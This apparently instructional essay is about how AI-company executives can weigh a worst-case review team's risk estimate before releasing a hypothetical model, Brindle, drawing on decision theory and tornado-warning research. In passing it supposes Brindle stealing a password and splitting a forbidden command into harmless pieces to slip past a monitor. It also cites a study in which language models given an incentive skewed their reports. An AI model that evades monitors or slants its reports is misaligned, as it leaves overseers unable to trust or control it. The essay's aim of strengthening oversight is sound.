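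Even a team that would prefer to be honest has a reason to exaggerate. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models readers who expect exaggeration and would take the plain truth to mean something milder. Almost every sender in the model therefore exaggerates, although readers allow for it and the senders gain little. Claims can also only go so high, so the most serious cases get the same label as slightly less serious ones. The exaggeration shrinks when the sender has more to lose by misreporting, for instance because someone audits the claims.

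The size of a slant can also change when readers learn about it. In the coin-jar experiment described earlier, the jars held an average of $18.16. Cain reports that advisers who earned more when the estimators were accurate suggested $16.48 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were high suggested $20.16 if the estimators didn't know about this conflict of interest and $24.16 if they did. Subtracting the $3.68 slant measured when the conflict was secret would have left the advice given after disclosure $4 above that of the advisers rewarded for accuracy.

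Readers may also struggle to apply a discount. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. The figures strongly influenced the students' answers, and the effect was not significantly different when the researchers warned them that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. An executive who has read "90%" may therefore still be influenced by it after deciding to ignore it.

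A fixed discount works best when the slant is constant and the author doesn't react to the correction. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested language models that knew a true value but had an incentive to make a reader overestimate it. In the basic versions of the test, the models generally reported the true value plus the bias they had been given, so a reader who knew the bias could subtract it to recover the true value. With a bias of 0.12, their messages carried about 4.5 times as much information as theory predicts for a strategic adviser. A company that used a language model as its worst-case team might be able to measure the slant by having it assess models the company already understood. The company would have to keep checking, because the language model could exaggerate more if it learned about the discount.

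Subtracting the average exaggeration can also leave a poor estimate. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) shows that a reader may learn less from a well-informed sender whose preferences differ from the reader's than from a sender who has seen only one or two examples. This happens when extreme examples are fairly common, because the well-informed sender can pick one that reveals little about the typical case, even after the reader corrects for the slant. A sender who can commit in advance to a way of choosing examples will send the most informative one, however different its preferences are. Before testing, the company could therefore have its worst-case team state which results it will report.

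### Using the findings instead of the figure

The executives can avoid this contest by ignoring the team's 60% and looking at what it found. They start from the neutral estimate of 10%. Under the error rates assumed earlier, an unchecked alarm raises the chance of a serious flaw to 15%, a failure that others reproduce raises it to 68%, and a search that finds nothing lowers it to 1.4%. These numbers would be the same if the team had written 90% instead of 60%. The executives should treat the developer the same way, ignoring its 1% and checking whether its monitor stops Brindle's own commands.

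This is close to the Bayesian ideal of treating each opinion as evidence and asking how likely its author was to give it. Baccelli and Stewart's *Support for Geometric Pooling* identifies conditions under which averaging log-odds gives the same result, but describes them as restrictive.

If the executives have to decide before anyone checks the alarm, they should withhold Brindle. The 15% chance of a flaw is slightly too high, making release worth about −0.2, compared with 0 for withholding it. But they would do much better to check the alarm first. On the same error rates, the team would raise an alarm on 635 of every 1,000 models like Brindle, and other engineers would reproduce the failure in 140 of them, including all 95 flawed ones. The executives would withhold those 140 and release the other 495, all of them sound. Checking first is therefore worth an average of 495 ÷ 635, or about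 0.78, per alarm.

Checking is still worthwhile even if it sometimes misses a real flaw. If engineers could reproduce only 70 of the 95 correct alarms, the executives would release 25 flawed models along with the 495 sound ones. The gain from checking would fall to about 0.5, or half the value of releasing a sound model. The executives should skip the check only if the delay would lose more value than that.

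The original alarm may influence people even after the check. In *Decisions with weather warnings when waiting is an option* (2024), participants could pay for protection after an unreliable early warning or wait for a more reliable one, by which time protection would cost more. When they waited, the reliability of the early warning still affected what they did after receiving the second. The executives could guard against this by writing down, before the check, what they will do if it succeeds and if it fails.

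This approach also gives the team a reason not to raise too many alarms. At the 80% false-alarm rate considered earlier, an unchecked alarm would leave the chance of a flaw below the 12.5% threshold, so the executives could release Brindle without waiting for a check.

The approach has weaknesses. A company may not know its team's error rates. If the neutral estimators had already read the team's report, starting from their 10% would count the same finding twice. And nobody can reproduce an argument about something that hasn't happened, such as the claim that Brindle could learn to split a forbidden command into harmless pieces. For such arguments, the neutral estimators could record their estimate before and after reading them, with their reasons for any change. If they moved from 10% to 14%, the executives would know the argument had changed the decision and could examine it more closely.

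### Rules for people who distrust the probabilities

Some people will reasonably doubt all these figures, because there is no long record of flawed AI models to estimate them from. Decision theorists have proposed rules that don't need probabilities.

*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −7 if Brindle is released and 0 if it is withheld, so someone following this rule would withhold it. They would also withhold every other model unless they could completely rule out a serious flaw, however reassuring the tests were. The choice depends on which outcomes people list. If withholding Brindle could let a careless competitor do harm valued at −10, the same person would release it.

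The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule in which people choose how much weight to give the best outcome and give the rest to the worst. If the weight on the best outcome is *w*, releasing Brindle scores *w* − 7(1 − *w*), which is positive only when *w* is above 0.875. This matches the 12.5% threshold, but *w* describes the executives' optimism, so it doesn't change when someone reproduces the password theft.

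Neither side can exploit these rules by exaggerating a probability, but evidence also has no effect unless it rules out an outcome. A better compromise is to ask the neutral estimators for a range and use its worst end. Suppose they say 5% to 20%. At 20%, releasing Brindle isn't worth the risk, so cautious executives would withhold it. If the worst-case team then searched hard and found nothing, the range would fall to between about 0.7% and 3%, and even cautious executives could release it. The range should come from the neutral estimators because if the worst-case team set the upper end, it could stop any release by writing a high number.

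The argument for precaution is strongest when nobody can undo the harm. Suppose another month of testing would reveal any serious flaw in Brindle, but the delay would lose a tenth of the benefit of a sound model. At a 10% chance of a flaw, releasing it now is worth 0.2, while waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If the company could reverse most of the damage, so that a flawed model did a harm of only 1 instead of 7, releasing now would be worth 0.8, almost as much as waiting. A developer should therefore be more cautious about publishing a model's weights, which it can't take back, than about a trial with ten customers. This argument supports waiting while there is something to learn, but it doesn't support withholding a model forever.

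### Whether anyone will use a separate report

A worst-case report is easier to ignore if it stays out of the average. Israel's official objectors apparently failed to change their readers' minds before October 2023. Averaging at least gives the team's number some effect. But a larger number shifts the average by the same amount whether the team found a stolen password or just wrote a larger number, so averaging is a poor way to make executives pay attention.

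Executives who have already decided to release Brindle could also commission a separate report, file it, and later cite it as proof that they considered the risks. Nemeth's work on assigned objectors suggests that they might even become more confident. To test for this, the company could ask the executives, before the team begins work, what finding would make them withhold the model. If they can't name one, the company shouldn't claim that the review informed its decision. The company could also check whether it had booked the launch event and told customers when to expect Brindle before the team began. If so, the report was unlikely to change much.

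### False alarms and tornado warnings

Readers may also start to ignore a team that keeps raising alarms. On the rates assumed here, 85% of the team's alarms would be false. American tornado forecasters face a similar problem. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that 74% of tornado warnings over five years were false alarms, meaning no tornado touched down in the warned area while the warning was in force.

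Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where a larger share of warnings had been false, tornadoes killed and injured more people, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. However, casualty records don't show whether people ignored the warnings.

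Trainor and colleagues asked people, within a month of a severe storm, what they had actually done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, with roughly 18% lower odds for each ten-percentage-point increase in the false-alarm ratio. Yet people didn't seem to know how common false alarms were. About 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. The researchers urged caution about their result, partly because they couldn't explain how false alarms affected people who hadn't noticed them.

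The evidence that false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings is mixed. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that the actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people in the southeastern United States took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to protect themselves. Much of the earlier research on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods also found no effect. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), which models how communities respond to flood warnings, describes the existence of the effect as "still debatable".

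The evidence makes alarm fatigue plausible but doesn't show how strong it would be in a company. Executives might be more prone to it than the public, because they hear every alarm from the same team and usually find out whether anyone could reproduce the failure. They also have a commercial reason to stop listening. But unlike a family with a tornado approaching, they can have an alarm checked before they act.

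Telling the team to stay quiet unless it is certain would be a bad solution. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) studied both kinds of error, and Trainor and colleagues summarise its results as linking both to lower trust in the forecasters. Lower trust went with less willingness to respond to a hypothetical future warning. A team that missed a serious flaw could therefore lose its readers' confidence too.

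A better solution is to have engineers try to reproduce the alarms before the executives get a report. Only about a third of the alarms they could reproduce would concern sound models. The executives should still be able to see the full list, since some real flaws will be hard to reproduce.

Attaching a probability to each alarm may also help. In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, described in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), people trusted and followed weather warnings more when the warnings included a probability. For Brindle, the neutral estimators should supply the figure. An executive who reads "15%, not yet checked" will probably be less annoyed by a false alarm than one who reads "this model is dangerous".

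### Making executives answer

A company can make a separate report harder to ignore by requiring a written answer to each finding before release. The person answering would have to fix the problem, dispute the finding with evidence, or accept the risk and explain why. American transport regulation has a similar rule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations. But when it makes one to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.

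If Brindle's worst-case team reports that nobody can reverse a leak of hospital records, the developer might reply in writing that it will not sell Brindle to hospitals. The team can then point out that insurers and pharmacies hold medical records too. Without the written answer, the team might not have discovered that the developer had considered only hospitals. A written answer also makes it harder for the developer to use the report just to look careful, because anyone investigating later can see who accepted the risk and why.

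Executives can satisfy this duty with empty replies, such as "we take this seriously and will continue to monitor it". Someone other than the developer should therefore judge whether each answer deals with the finding, and the neutral estimators are well placed to do so. The team can also abuse the process by submitting 200 trivial findings to delay a release. The company could require full answers to the ten findings that the team considers most serious and short answers to the rest. Executives would then also learn what the team is most worried about.

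A company should also score the team's past warnings by whether other engineers reproduced the failures, which it can learn within weeks. It can rarely learn whether a withheld model would have caused a disaster. The team could state the probability that each finding will be reproduced, separately from its argument against release. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. If engineers reproduce 2 of 10 findings, a team that said 60% for each scores 0.32, while one that said 20% scores 0.16. Exaggeration would then worsen the team's score, which should reduce it if the model in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* is right.

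The score should apply only to these probabilities, because the team's job is still to argue for danger. If the company punished the team for every finding that nobody could reproduce, its members would stop reporting uncertain ones. The company should also record serious flaws that the team missed and that customers or outside testers later found. With six releases a year and ten scored findings for each, it would have 60 results. That is enough to notice a team that habitually says 60% when it should say 20%, but not to distinguish 20% from 25%.
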